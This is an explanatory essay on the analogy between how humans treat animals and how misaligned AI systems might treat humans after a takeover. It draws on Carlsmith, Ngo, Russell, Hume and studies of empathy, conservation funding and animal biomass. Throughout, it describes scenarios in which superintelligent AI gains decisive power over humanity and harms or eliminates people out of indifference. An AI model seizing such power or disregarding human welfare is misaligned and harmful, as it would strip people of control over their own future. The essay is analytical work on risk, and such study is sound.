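# Why AI systems might treat humans worse than humans treat animals

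## The animal analogy and what it predicts for humans

If AI systems came to hold power over humans, they might treat humans worse than humans treat animals, because much of what protects some animals from humans could be missing between humans and AI. Many people still use the treatment of animals to predict how AI would treat humans, since it is the clearest case on Earth of one kind of mind holding power over others.

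The question is part of the study of existential risk from AI, the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. A superintelligence is an AI system, or a group of systems, far more capable than humans at nearly every task. An AI system is misaligned if its goals differ from those its developers intended. In an AI takeover, misaligned AI systems gain effectively all power over what happens on Earth. The prediction concerns how humans would fare after a takeover. How likely a takeover is, and how AI would behave if humans stayed in charge of it, are separate questions.

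### The argument and its modern form

Written out, the animal analogy runs like this:

1. Humans hold decisive power over other animals.
2. Under that power animals fare as they do. People keep some as companions, eat others, and clear away the habitat of many more.
3. After a takeover, AI systems would hold decisive power over humans.
4. So humans would fare roughly as animals do now.

The relationship between humans and animals and the one between AI systems and humans both involve a large gap in power. That gap alone does not explain how animals fare, so it is not enough to predict how AI systems would treat humans. A dog's owner and a rat-catcher have about the same power over the animals they deal with, but how they use it depends on what they want, how useful the animal is, what they would lose by leaving it alone, and whether it can do damage.

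The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the shortest modern version of the argument, called the "second species" argument. Its one premise is that artificial general intelligences (AIs that match humans across the whole range of intellectual work) would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans. Its conclusion is "That's scary." Carlsmith uses the argument when he has time for only two sentences on AI risk. He says its logic is very far from airtight, but he values it as an intuition pump, a picture that gets people to take a possibility seriously.

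Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) fills in the missing steps, arguing that developers will build AIs much more intelligent than humans. These will be autonomous agents with long-term, large-scale goals, partly because many training environments reward goal-directed behaviour and partly because goals sometimes generalise to a larger scope. By default the goals will be misaligned, since human wishes are complicated and existing tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate. Humans control the world by coordinating complex societies and deploying advanced technology, and AIs will eventually do those things better. Humanity could then become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth.

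The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the same predicament "the gorilla problem". In a passage reproduced in *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024), he points out that the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally gave rise to the human lineage, and that gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow".

Carlsmith raised several objections to this reasoning in an earlier report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them, so greater intelligence does not automatically bring control. Human control over other species is also limited, and it may depend less on intelligence than this reasoning implies, since a single human without help or education would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Finally, humans will control many aspects of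 the process that builds and empowers AI systems, whereas gorillas had no such control over human evolution.

Most of these objections concern whether AI systems would gain decisive power, so they are much weaker against a prediction that assumes a takeover. The objection about who builds the AI still applies, because humans can try to give AI systems good goals, whereas animals never had the chance to shape ours. Even a failed attempt might leave a system with some concern for humans for their own sake, however small.

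Ngo's argument, too, ends with humans losing control and leaves open what happens to them next. The animal analogy can help answer that question, although many people who expect the worst from a takeover reach that conclusion without mentioning animals. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of reasoning in AI-risk debates, counted 14 chains of argument, from 12 speakers, in which a misaligned superintelligence eliminates humanity. A central step in those chains is that most possible goals have no place for humans. Another 6 chains, from 4 speakers, started from the intelligence gap and the ability of a far more intelligent entity to predict and exploit a weaker one. These arguments rest on general reasoning about goals and abilities. The animal analogy adds a record of how humans have treated less intelligent species, which is more evidence than most arguments about superintelligence can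 offer, provided the record carries over to AI.

### Hume's creatures

The philosopher David Hume described the same structure in 1751, in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*. He argued that justice, by which he mainly meant the rules of property and mutual restraint, exists because it is useful to society and lapses where it is useless. To test this, he imagined unlimited abundance, people who care for strangers as much as for themselves, a shipwreck, and a good man who has fallen among ruffians. He thought the rules of justice would lose their point in each case.

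Hume then imagined a species living among humans that could reason, but was so weak in body and mind that it could never resist or make humans "feel the effects of their resentment". He thought the laws of humanity would bind people to give these creatures "gentle usage", but justice would not restrain people at all. The creatures could own nothing: "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions". Only human compassion and kindness would limit what people did to them. He added that this is plainly the situation of men with regard to animals.

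Hume's passage describes rational creatures, so it fits an AI takeover, with humans as the weaker side, better than it fits animals. It also separates two restraints on the strong that people easily confuse: justice, which protects the weak when they can cause trouble or when the strong gain from dealing with them on fair terms, and what Hume calls humanity, which protects them when the strong feel compassion for them.

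*Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable* (Zagorac, 2015) concludes that the sentiment Hume calls humanity is not enough to protect the vulnerable on its own. On Zagorac's reading, people can feel it for any creature whose pleasure or pain touches them, including animals, but they mostly act on it for family, friends and others close by, and not reliably even then. It contains no general requirement to help, so on Hume's account a person who does nothing for distant sufferers is not vicious, only less admirable than someone who helps. Humanity also depends on sympathy, which for Hume is a mechanism that carries feelings from one mind to another.

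Hume's own next example is stronger evidence against relying on gentle usage than anything in Zagorac's critique. He writes that the superiority of Europeans over "barbarous Indians" tempted Europeans to imagine that they stood on the same footing towards them as towards animals, and that they threw off the restraints of justice "and even of humanity". So gentle usage failed even within a single species, where sympathy should have worked best. A less greedy power might have behaved better, since Europeans wanted land, labour and gold from the people they conquered, but gentle usage would then depend on the strong wanting little.

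Hume was writing about human nature, so he could assume that nearly everyone has some sympathy. That assumption may not hold for an AI system, whose motives come from training. Such a system might neither care about humans nor wish to harm them. If so, Hume's "only check" would be missing, and what happens to humans would depend on whether they are useful, dangerous or in the way.

*Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (Van Belle, 2026) lists parents and children, humans and extraterrestrials, and ordinary and bioengineered humans as other partial analogies for the relationship between artificial superintelligence (ASI) and humans. These provide less evidence than the animal analogy, because parents and children are kin and nobody has yet observed how an alien civilisation or an engineered superhuman treats ordinary humans.

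Van Belle also proposes that a superintelligence may treat humans decently if it expects a stronger successor, in the hope that the successor will treat it decently in turn. Van Belle gives this principle a high confidence rating, but notes that no empirical evidence supports any of the principles on the list. The record with animals is not encouraging, because people have imagined beings more powerful than themselves for as long as there have been religions, and few have stopped farming chickens as a result.

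### Five animals, four measures

Humans treat animals in too many different ways for the analogy to give a single prediction. *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (2025), which also uses human-animal relations as a model for superintelligence, names domestication, experimentation, companionship and consumption. In all of these, people want something from the animal. People want nothing from a much larger number of animals, but human decisions still determine whether they live or die, because they eat people's food or live on land that people have a use for. Five cases give a better idea of the range.

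A pet dog's owners are fond of it. They feed it, pay for its medical care and mourn it. They also decide where it goes, whether it breeds and often when it dies. Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) accepts an estimate of about 1 billion dogs worldwide as plausible, if on the high side. The estimate includes feral dogs, whose lives are much harder than a pet's. The world's dogs weigh about as much as all wild land mammals combined.

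Broilers, the chickens that farmers raise for meat, typically spend their few weeks of life in crowded sheds, growing fast enough to strain their legs and hearts. People slaughter more than 73 billion chickens a year, according to 2021 figures from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) reported by the trade outlet Green Queen. Green Queen also cites an estimate that 74% of farmed land animals live on factory farms.

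Roughly a thousand mountain gorillas are left, in a few national parks in central Africa. People cleared much of the surrounding forest for farming and now guard what remains. Rangers patrol against poachers, vets treat injured gorillas, and tourists pay well to visit. Russell chose gorillas as an example of helplessness, but they could equally well be an example of a species that people protected late and only partly.

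Another example is a squirrel in a valley that a new dam will soon flood. The engineers want electricity, and the valley is the right shape for a dam. Nobody involved has anything against squirrels, but nobody considers them in the decision either. When the water rises, the squirrel drowns or, if it is lucky, finds room uphill. Squirrels survive as a species because the reservoir floods only that valley.

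Rats in granaries eat grain that people want, so people kill them with traps, poison and cats. Of the five animals, the rat is the only one that people set out to kill because of what it does while alive. Yet rats thrive. Our World in Data lists rats, squirrels and bats among the mammals with the largest populations, and rodents and bats make up over 90% of all mammals by number. Rats survive because they breed fast, hide well and are expensive to eradicate, and human mercy has little to do with it. This fits Carlsmith's point that human control over other species has limits. A superintelligence might not have those limits, which should worry anyone who takes comfort from the rat's survival.

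"Worse" is as loose a word as "treat". It can refer to any of these:

- survival of the kind, meaning whether any members remain at all;
- the number left alive;
- the welfare of individuals, meaning how good or bad their lives are, including how they die;
- freedom, meaning how far individuals and groups run their own lives.

| | Survival of the kind | Number left alive | Welfare of individuals | Freedom |
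|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet dog | Secure | Up to about 1 billion dogs, feral ones included | Often good | Small |
| Broiler chicken | Secure while people want the meat | Billions at any time | Very poor | Almost none |
| Mountain gorilla | Endangered, under guard | About a thousand | Fair, with some veterinary care | Wide, inside the park |
| Squirrel in the valley | Secure elsewhere | Very many, few or none in the valley | An ordinary wild life, then the flood | Full until the flood |
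| Rat in the granary | Secure in spite of people | Very many | A wild life, often a painful death | Full, but under attack |

The animals rank differently depending on the measure. Chickens are at or near the top for numbers but at the bottom for welfare and freedom. Gorillas are last for numbers and survival but do fairly well on the rest. Dogs do well on everything except freedom.

The choice of measure matters a great deal when humans are in these positions. If AI systems kept a few thousand people in a pleasant reserve, humanity would have survived, but the fall in its numbers would be the worst catastrophe in its history. If they kept eight billion people the way farmers keep broiler chickens, humanity would do very well on survival and numbers, but hardly anyone would choose that outcome. Extinction is the worst possible result for survival and numbers, but its place on the welfare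 scale is less clear, because it leaves nobody to suffer and some people would prefer it to a broiler's life.

The claim that AI would treat humans worse than humans treat animals is incomplete without specifying the animal and the measure. AI could easily treat humans worse than people treat their dogs, but it would be hard for it to leave humans with worse welfare than broiler chickens kept in sheds.

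### The record in figures

Which of the five cases is typical depends on what one counts. The broadest measure available is biomass, the total weight of the living animals in a group. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon et al., 2025) estimates that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly the same as humans and their domesticated mammals combined. The biomass of wild mammals has since fallen by more than half, while that of humans and domesticated mammals has risen to about 1,100 million tonnes. *Humanity Rises As Wildlife Recedes*, from Weizmann USA, the American arm of the lead researchers' institute, puts the current figure for wild mammals at about 60 million tonnes, a fall of 70%. Over the same period, the biomass of humans rose by about 700% and that of domesticated animals by about 400%.

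Humans now make up 36% of the world's mammals by weight, livestock and pets 59%, and wild mammals 5%, according to Our World in Data. The wild figures are the least certain. For land mammals, they come from population reports for about 6% of species and a statistical model for the rest, and estimates for the nineteenth century are based on even less evidence. But Our World in Data judges that other assumptions would change the wild share by only a few percentage points, so humans and their animals would still far outweigh wild mammals.

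The total weight of land mammals has roughly quadrupled since 1850. Humans took living space from other species, but they also used fertiliser, fossil fuels and better crops to increase how much life the land could support. Nearly all of the extra growth went to humans and the animals they had a use for. Being useful to people has greatly increased these species' numbers, but it has often made life terrible for the individual animals.

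Marine mammals show that species can survive even as their populations shrink dramatically. Greenspoon and colleagues estimate that marine mammal biomass has fallen by about 70% since the 1850s, while only about 2% of marine mammal species went extinct over that time. Extinction counts alone therefore understate the harm humans did to whales. Biomass has recovered moderately in recent decades, so people can change course before a species is gone, but they did so late, when populations were already much reduced.

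Farmed animals make up most of the rest of the record. Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts*, which draws on FAO data, reports that 87,896,729,120 land animals were slaughtered in 2024, nearly eleven for every person alive. Chickens are by far the largest group, followed by ducks at 4.2 billion. The total rose by about 1.85% that year, while the human population grew by 0.87%. It understates deaths in farming. Fish are excluded because the FAO records them by weight, and Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year* notes that the total also leaves out other deaths in production, such as those of male chicks in the egg industry.

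The number of land animals that people kill for meat has risen for sixty years. Yet Van Belle's review of the literature finds that the public, professionals and policymakers generally favour reducing the suffering of animals that may be sentient, though with far weaker protections than humans get. A forecast of the next sixty years of poultry farming based on how people in 1965 said they felt about cruelty to animals would have been badly wrong. This is a reason to be cautious about predicting an AI system's behaviour from the values it professes.

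The causes of wildlife loss are the part of the animal analogy most relevant to an indifferent AI. *The direct drivers of recent global anthropogenic biodiversity loss* (Jaureguiberry, Titeux et al., 2022) screened more than 45,000 studies and kept 163 that directly compared at least two of five causes. Comparing causes within the same study kept the ranking from simply reflecting which cause scientists had studied most. Changes in land and sea use caused the most loss, chiefly through the spread and intensification of cropland and animal farming. Direct exploitation came second, mostly fishing, logging, hunting and the wildlife trade, and pollution came third. Climate change and invasive species mattered significantly less than the top two.

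The order is somewhat uncertain. Land and sea use did not lead exploitation by a statistically significant margin overall, although it did on land. In the oceans, exploitation came first and climate change second. Nearly 30% of the individual comparisons contradicted the overall ranking, and most of the studies did not cover effects before 1970.

Even so, it shows that people can do great harm to animals without disliking them. People who turn a forest into a soy field want the land, and the animals happen to live on it, as with the squirrel and the dam. Trawler crews who empty a fishing ground want the animals themselves, but they need not dislike them either. People do sometimes set out to get rid of a species, such as rats, but that kind of hostility is not among the five causes and accounts for at most part of the hunting. An AI system could therefore do great harm to humans without hating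 them, much as a farmer harms orangutans because he wants the land they live on.

The ranking cannot explain why so many animals are still here. Some survive because people protect them, others because people profit from them, and a great many because nobody has yet found a use for the place where they live. These reasons matter as much as the causes of loss for a forecast about humans, because humans would lack any protection that does not carry over to their relationship with AI.

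### What a difference must do to support "worse"

A disanalogy is a difference between the human-animal and AI-human relationships that affects whether an inference from the first to the second holds. Some differences are easy to find but don't help much in predicting how AI systems would treat anyone, such as the fact that they run on electricity and do not sleep.

Humans share ancestors with gorillas but not with AI. This difference supports a worse forecast for humans only if kinship, or the sense of it, has improved how people treat gorillas. The forecast also requires that nothing similar influences how AI treats humans, that nothing else has the same effect, and that the loss shows up on a specified measure. Arguments on this subject often show that a protection is absent without asking whether it did much for animals.

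A difference between the two cases can also help humans on one measure and hurt them on another. Humans eat animals, and this is the main reason broiler chickens live miserable lives and the main reason people keep billions of them. An AI has no need to eat humans, which is good news for human welfare but bad news for human numbers.

The forecast also depends on which animal the analogy starts from. Without human affection, a dog's life would change completely, but the squirrels' lives would not, because the dam's engineers had no affection for them to begin with. Differences in affection can therefore lower the forecast for humans from the treatment of dogs or gorillas to that of the squirrels, but no further. For humans to fare worse than the squirrels, the flood would have to be large enough to leave no other valley to live in, or the AI would need a reason to want humans gone.

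Several differences could plausibly lead AI systems to treat humans worse or better than humans treat animals. People feel more for animals that are like them and for those with charisma, meaning traits such as size, face and fur that make people favour some species. AI systems may have no comparable sympathy for humans. People also grow attached to individual pets, and a minority campaign for animals they will never meet, but AI systems may form no such attachments and include no such minority. However, developers train AI systems on human writing and try to make them care about people, which could give them more regard for humans than humans have for most animals.

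The two cases also differ in the interests of the more powerful side. Animals that people use stay numerous while they are useful, but horses declined after engines arrived. Humans might soon have nothing to offer an AI that it could not get elsewhere using fewer resources. Humans also need breathable air, fresh water and living soil, and in looking after these for themselves they keep many other species alive by accident. Machines could do without most of that. An AI would also have to give up a share of its resources to leave humans alive. That share might be tiny for a system with the whole solar system to draw on, but it might be larger during a rapid industrial expansion on Earth, when AI-run mines, factories and power plants would compete with humans for land and energy.

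Finally, humans are more dangerous than gorillas, which could lead an AI to treat humans either better or worse. Humans can sabotage, fight back, or build a second AI to rival the first. Hume thought that creatures come under the protection of justice when they can make the strong feel their resentment. But the ability to do harm can also get a creature killed, as when people poison the rats in a granary.

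## Kinship and charisma: how likeness to humans protects some animals

Hume's gentle usage depends on the strong feeling compassion for the weak, and human compassion for animals is very uneven. People hold vigils for a gorilla that a zoo has shot, and they boil lobsters alive. One explanation is that people care more about animals that resemble them. If that is why gorillas have rangers and vets, humans might have nothing comparable to rely on under AI systems. The argument goes:

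1. People's concern for a species rises with its likeness to humans.
2. This concern comes from evolved responses to faces, eyes, voices and helpless young.
3. AI systems did not evolve these responses.
4. So humans living under AI systems would lack a protection that some animals have.

The first two premises are claims about human psychology, and researchers have tested the first much more directly than the second.

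### Fifty-two species in photographs

For *Empathy and compassion toward other species decrease with evolutionary divergence time* (2019), Miralles, Raymond and Lecointre showed pairs of photographs to about 3,500 people online in late 2018. The photographs covered 52 species: humans, 46 other animals, four plants and a fungus. Each person saw 22 pairs and answered the same question about each. Some people chose which of the two they felt better able to understand, in its feelings or emotions (empathy). The others chose whose life they would spare first if both were in danger of death (compassion). A species' score is the share of its pairings in which people chose it.

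To limit other influences, the researchers showed the photographs without names or any other information. They used four different individuals of each species, all adults, because young mammals attract extra empathy. They left out domestic animals, which people have bred partly for their appeal, and some species popular from film and television, using a beluga instead of a bottlenose dolphin, for example. After excluding minors, careless raters, incomplete answers and anyone who was not European, they had 2,347 participants.

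Empathy scores ran from 0.12 to 0.91 and compassion scores from 0.08 to 0.79. Both fell as the time since a species last shared an ancestor with humans increased. That time ranged from about 7 million years for the chimpanzee to about 1.5 billion for plants. The decline stopped at roughly 611 million years for empathy and 565 million for compassion, with a margin of error of around 100 million years or more either way. Empathy scores levelled off at about the divide between jawed vertebrates and more distant animals such as lampreys, insects and snails, but Miralles and colleagues suspect that having a recognisable head and a front and back may be what matters. Scallops and the relatives of starfish have no obvious head, and people gave them empathy scores as low as those of plants.

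The researchers' explanation is that kinship matters because it produces visible likeness. Animals closely related to humans have inherited more of the same visible features, such as eyes, limbs and faces, from a common ancestor, and these features set off reactions that people normally have to one another. If so, the argument about AI is less secure than it first appears, because an AI cannot share an ancestor with humans but could come to resemble them in other ways.

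Empathy and compassion scores were closely correlated (0.87), but the tick and the oak were striking exceptions. Both received about the same empathy scores as their relatives, but on compassion the tick scored well below all the other low scorers and the oak far above the other plants. Miralles and colleagues suggest that people felt antipathy towards the tick, a parasite, rather than just a lack of concern. Danger alone cannot explain this, because the great white shark received more compassion than its empathy score or its evolutionary distance from humans would predict. They suggest that the oak benefited from its size, long life, symbolic importance and perhaps an upright shape that faintly recalls a person.

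People will spare something whose feelings they cannot imagine, and they will let a creature such as a tick die because of what it does to them. The tick is the more worrying case for predicting how AI might treat humans, because an AI that found people troublesome might care less about them than about things it had no opinion about.

In a follow-up study, *Self-perceived empathic abilities of people with autism towards living beings*, Miralles, Grandgeorge and Raymond (2022) gave the empathy test to 202 autistic adults. Their scores for other species followed almost the same order as everyone else's, but they gave humans only 0.53, about level with reptiles and amphibians. The comparison group gave humans 0.87, slightly below the orangutan's 0.91, even though no species is closer to humans than humans themselves. Participants were rating how easily they could read another creature's feelings,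 so the autistic adults' low score for humans does not show that they cared less about people.

A system trained on a vast amount of human writing may understand what people feel far better than a keeper understands a gorilla and still, like a good con artist, not care about those people. The animal analogy depends on whether the AI would care, and skill at reading people is poor evidence that it would.

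The survey also has limits as evidence about animals. It recorded what people said they would do in an imaginary emergency, when they had nothing to lose. Their choices between pairs of animals show the order of their preferences but not how strong those preferences are, so someone who would save the orangutan over the lizard without hesitation counts the same as someone who could barely decide. The raters were all European, and Miralles and colleagues want the test repeated with hunter-gatherers and herders before anyone applies the result to all of humanity.

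*Experience with animals, religion, and social integration predict anthropomorphism across five countries* (Amici, Gomez-Melara and colleagues, 2025) seems to support their caution. It reports a survey of 741 adults in Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Mexico and Spain. On a scale from 0 to 1, respondents' average rating for emotions was 0.87 for monkeys and 0.86 for other animals. For intentions the figures were 0.75 and 0.74, and for free will they were the same. Only Christians and people without a religion rated monkeys as more conscious than other animals. Beliefs about animals' minds may not match concern for them, and respondents may have taken "other animals" to mean dogs and cows rather than clams. Still, monkeys' close kinship with humans made very little difference to these ratings. The first premise holds as a rough ordering, at least for Europeans looking at photographs, but how much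 likeness to humans matters elsewhere remains uncertain.

### Faces, voices and helpless young

*Why Humans Prefer Phylogenetically Closer Species* (Ragusa, 2025) reviews mechanisms that might explain this preference. The central one is prediction. The human brain has a detailed model of how people move and show emotion, and applies it to animals. Mammals fit this model fairly well because their facial muscles, vocal range and limb movements resemble ours. A snake or a beetle fits it badly, so people are less sure what it feels, or whether it feels anything, and care less about it. Hormones may strengthen the effect, since oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding, can rise in both dogs and their owners when they look into each other's eyes. Culture adds to it, since most animals in children's books are mammals with human voices and worries.

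These explanations are plausible, but Ragusa's review offers no new data and does not establish how much each mechanism contributes. It also lists weaknesses in the underlying research. Studies often compare good photographs of mammals with poor ones of insects, ask people how they feel instead of observing what they do, and draw mostly on Western participants.

There is modest evidence that people can hear something of what a farm animal feels in its voice, though they often get it wrong. In *Age, empathy, familiarity, domestication and call features enhance human perception*, Greenall, Cornu and colleagues (2022) played the calls of horses, pigs, goats, cattle, wild boar and Przewalski's horses to 1,024 people from 48 countries. Participants heard two calls from the same animal, without being told the species or the situation, and judged in which call it was more agitated or happier. They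 beat chance on agitation for three of the six species and on happiness for four. Their success rate on happiness ranged from 33% to 68%.

The ethologist Konrad Lorenz proposed that people want to look after creatures with a "baby schema", a set of infant features that includes a large head, big eyes set low in the face, round cheeks and a soft, rounded body. *Lorenz's classic 'baby schema'* (Kawaguchi and Waller, 2024) reviews more than half a century of research on the idea. When experimenters alter photographs of infants to exaggerate these features, people find the faces cuter and feel more inclined to care for the child. The effect extends to animals and even to the fronts of cars. *Baby schema in human and animal faces induces cuteness perception* (Borgi, Cogliati-Dezza and colleagues, 2014) reports a test of the effect on children aged three to six, using altered pictures of people,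 dogs and cats. The children looked longer at the more babyish faces of all three species.

Much less is known about whether other animals respond this way. Kawaguchi and Waller found so few tests that they cannot rule out that the extreme sensitivity is unique to humans. If it is, the second premise becomes stronger and the outlook for humans slightly worse, because there would be little reason to expect a mind to have a soft spot for babies just because it is intelligent.

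The protection animals get from this response may also be accidental. *The Complexity of the Human–Animal Bond* describes a theory that empathy towards animals is a side effect of empathy towards people, especially infants. A seal pup has big eyes and a round head, so it receives some of the care that evolved for babies. AI systems have no babies, so they have no such care to extend to humans.

People care more about some animals than their kinship with humans would suggest. Ragusa's examples are octopuses, which solve problems and seem to play, and parrots and whales, which learn from one another and have elaborate social lives. People care less about rats, bats and hyenas, even though these are mammals. Attitudes can also change quickly. In experiments Ragusa cites, a short lesson on what insects or reptiles do for an ecosystem made people more willing to protect them, sometimes within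 a single session.

These exceptions are mildly encouraging for humans. If an AI's concern depended on signs of intelligence and social life, humans would show more of them than any other animal. But the AI could also compare humans with itself, and it might treat them badly even if their abilities impressed it, just as people eat octopuses despite being impressed that they can open jars.

### Charisma and conservation money

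*How is the concept of charisma used in the academic literature* (Isaac, Fukushima and colleagues, 2024) reports that the word "charisma" came into biology from church Latin, and that researchers now use it for species with some combination of large bodies, striking colours, distinctive behaviour and pleasant sounds. Nobody has established how consistently researchers use the word, and Isaac and colleagues planned to find out.

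Charisma overlaps with likeness to humans, but a species can have one without the other. All rays and skates are equally distant relatives of humans, and none has a face much like ours. Yet *Too threatened to try* (2026) finds that larger species of rays and skates attract considerably more research, as do those with a diamond-shaped body. *Drivers of species knowledge across the tree of life* (Mammola, Adamo and colleagues, 2023) found that, in a random sample of 3,019 species, closer relatives of humans drew more views on Wikipedia but no more scientific papers. Whether a species was useful or harmful to people was among the strongest predictors of both. Likeness to humans therefore attracts some public attention, but being useful or harmful to people attracts more.

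Attention takes little effort, so funding is a better test. *Limited and biased global conservation funding means most threatened species remain unsupported* (Guenard, Hughes and colleagues, 2025) examined about 14,600 conservation projects funded by 37 governments and non-governmental organisations from 1992 to 2016.

Reports of the total funding differ. The University of Hong Kong, the researchers' own institution, puts it at $1.93 billion in *Who Gets the Lion's Share?* (2025), while Down To Earth's *Wildlife conservation funds biased against smaller species* gives $1.963 billion. Lee (2025), in a departmental article also titled *Who Gets the Lion's Share?*, reports that projects covering several major groups of organisms received $73 million, or 3.7% of the funding. That implies a total of about $1.97 billion, so $1.96 billion is probably right and the lower figure may be missing a digit.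 The difference is under 2% and doesn't affect how the money was divided. Either total comes to less than $80 million a year, which the university equates to 0.3% of NASA's annual budget.

Science Media Centre Spain's *Conservation efforts focus on a few popular species* (2025) reports that vertebrates received 83% of the conservation funding. Plants and invertebrates got 6.6% each, and fungi and algae less than 0.2% between them. Funding was also uneven among vertebrates. Amphibians make up about a quarter of threatened vertebrate species, but Faunalytics' *You Win Some, You Lose Many* puts their share of the funding below 3%. Among reptiles, seven species of marine turtle received 87% of the money, while more than a thousand threatened lizards and snakes shared most of the rest. Hughes, Cannicci and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Toward a more effective funding model for conservation*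 that elephants alone attracted over $73.5 million for research, more than all 12,000 reptile species combined. Even among mammals, 92% of species received nothing.

How threatened a species is explains little of how this conservation money was distributed. Only about 6% of threatened species received any of it, while 29% of it went to species of "least concern", the safest category on the Red List, the standard international register of extinction risk. Grey wolves and brown bears are both in that category, and funders supported more than 500 projects for charismatic species like these. Nearly 40% of the money for single-species projects went to only 47 species.

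The European Union's LIFE programme, which funds conservation within Europe, shows a similar pattern. *Towards a taxonomically unbiased European Union biodiversity strategy for 2030* finds that the programme spent 468 times as much per known species on vertebrates as on invertebrates. Some of that gap arises because Europe has about 130,000 known invertebrate species and only 1,800 vertebrate species, but total spending was also more than six times higher for vertebrates.

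The 6% figure exaggerates the neglect. Hughes and colleagues attribute it to about 8,400 projects, close to the number in the database that dealt with a single species, so it may leave out species that benefited from broader projects. *The bias in saving nature* (2025) points out that the database also omits many local efforts and much of the work that protects whole habitats. A frog in a well-run national park has some protection even if no project funds work on its species. *Past conservation efforts reveal which actions lead to positive outcomes for species* counts any documented conservation action and finds that 58.7% of 12,574 threatened animal species had at least one in place. The two figures are compatible because most threatened animals get some help, often through where they live, but very few receive funding specifically for their species.

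Guenard and colleagues found no consistent link between how much funding a species received and whether its population recovered, according to Faunalytics. This result is hard to interpret, since a species may attract funding because it is in serious trouble. *The paradoxical extinction of the most charismatic animals* concludes that, without a radical change, most of the public's ten favourite animals will probably be extinct in the wild within a few decades. The public is largely unaware of this, because these animals appear so often in books, films and advertisements that people assume there are plenty left.

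### How weak a shield it is

The orangutan had the highest empathy score in the photograph survey, yet all three orangutan species are critically endangered. People in Europe feel they understand its emotions better than those of almost any other living thing, while farmers in Borneo and Sumatra clear its forest to plant oil palms. These are mostly different people, which is part of the problem. Concern protects an animal only when the people who feel it have some say over how the land is used and are willing to pay for the animal's protection.

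Pigs are a harder case for the argument, because the people who care about them often eat them too. Miralles and colleagues left out domestic animals, so they have no score for pigs. But pigs are as closely related to humans as dogs are, and much more closely than chickens or fish. They have expressive faces, they squeal when hurt, and their young have the round bodies and large heads that Lorenz described. Yet people slaughter well over a billion pigs a year, because the value of their meat outweighs whatever sympathy they arouse.

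Rats are even harder to explain by kinship, because they and squirrels share a more recent ancestor with humans than dogs do. If kinship determined how people treat animals, rats would live better than dogs. Dogs live better because people have bred them for thousands of years, find them useful, and grow attached to individual animals, none of which depends on how closely dogs are related to humans. Kinship explains some of why people treat gorillas well, but hardly any of the difference in how they treat the other animals they deal with.

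Defenders of the argument could reply that likeness still makes some difference. Nobody farms gorillas, and most countries that allow experiments on mice forbid or restrict them on great apes. Without its humanlike face and hands, the mountain gorilla would be just another large herbivore on good farmland, and people might well have cleared its few parks to grow potatoes by now. This seems right, and likeness to humans has probably saved a small number of species from extinction.

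But the number is small. Losing this protection could leave humans worse off than gorillas, but no worse off than the squirrels in the flooded valley or the 92% of mammal species without conservation funding. Many of those species are doing well because people have so far left their habitat alone.

Conservation money mostly keeps populations going and has much less effect on how individuals live. Losing a similar protection could affect whether humanity survives and how many people there are, but it would not by itself make human lives more like those of broiler chickens, which have never received conservation money.

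### Likeness without descent

The third premise is true, since no AI system descends from animals that had to read faces or raise young. But the conclusion also requires that AI systems have no comparable responses from any other source. Octopuses and humans separately evolved eyes that work in much the same way, and AI systems might similarly come to have concern by a different route. Developers train language models on vast amounts of human writing, much of it about love, grief and other people's troubles, and a system that learns to predict such writing has to learn a good deal about how human sympathy works. A survey of human feelings about orangutans can't show whether the system also acquires any of that sympathy, so answering that question would require studying the models themselves.

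If an AI took over human sympathies more or less as they stand, it would put humans close to the top of its list, well above where humans put most animals. The ordering that Miralles and colleagues measured has humans at its centre, and most participants chose a person over another mammal more than three-quarters of the time. The AI would presumably also acquire the rest of these attitudes, including the dislike of ticks and the ability to feel sorry for an animal without treating it differently, as people do when they pity pigs but still eat pork.

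An AI might instead learn the general rule of favouring whatever resembles oneself, in which case it would put other AI systems first. Humans could plausibly come second, since no other species writes, argues or does mathematics, and an AI trained on human writing would have more in common with people than with anything else alive.

The species most like humans are in a better position than ticks, but their record is not reassuring. Great apes are the closest living animals to humans, and every species of great ape other than humans is endangered or critically endangered. Neanderthals were closer to modern humans than any ape is, and the two interbred. Neanderthals are now extinct, though researchers still disagree about how much modern humans had to do with it.

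## Pets and the people who care about animals

People eat pigs and buy birthday presents for dogs. Kinship cannot explain the difference, much of which comes from attachment, a bond with one particular animal that grows out of living together. Attachment differs from charisma, which draws people to a kind of animal and can do so through a photograph alone. People become attached to tortoises, one-eyed cats and dogs that nobody else would take. Because the bond is with one animal, the existence of other dogs does not comfort an owner whose dog is dying.

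People's attachment to an animal can protect it even if it isn't charismatic, but only if someone lives with it. If AI systems cannot form such attachments to humans, they are unlikely to treat humans as well as people treat pet dogs.

### How the bond forms

Researchers have looked for the mechanism behind the human-dog bond in oxytocin, the bonding hormone. In the best-known study, *Oxytocin-gaze positive loop and the coevolution of human-dog bonds* (2015), Nagasawa, Mitsui and colleagues measured oxytocin in the urine of dogs and their owners before and after they spent half an hour together. It rose in the dogs that gazed longest at their owners and in those dogs' owners, but not in hand-reared wolves or the people who kept them. The researchers proposed a loop in which the dog's gaze raises the owner's oxytocin, the owner strokes and talks to the dog more, and the dog's oxytocin rises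 too, so it goes on gazing. MacLean and Hare, in *Dogs hijack the human bonding pathway*, likened this to the way a mother bonds with her infant.

The comparison with wolves has not held up well. Kekecs, Szollosi and colleagues (2016) reanalysed the data and found that 82% of the dog owners were women, against 55% of the wolf owners. Oxytocin rose in women whether they had a dog or a wolf, and stayed level or fell slightly in men. The study also had only 11 wolves, so it would miss the effect 71% of the time even if gazing affected wolf owners as strongly as dog owners.

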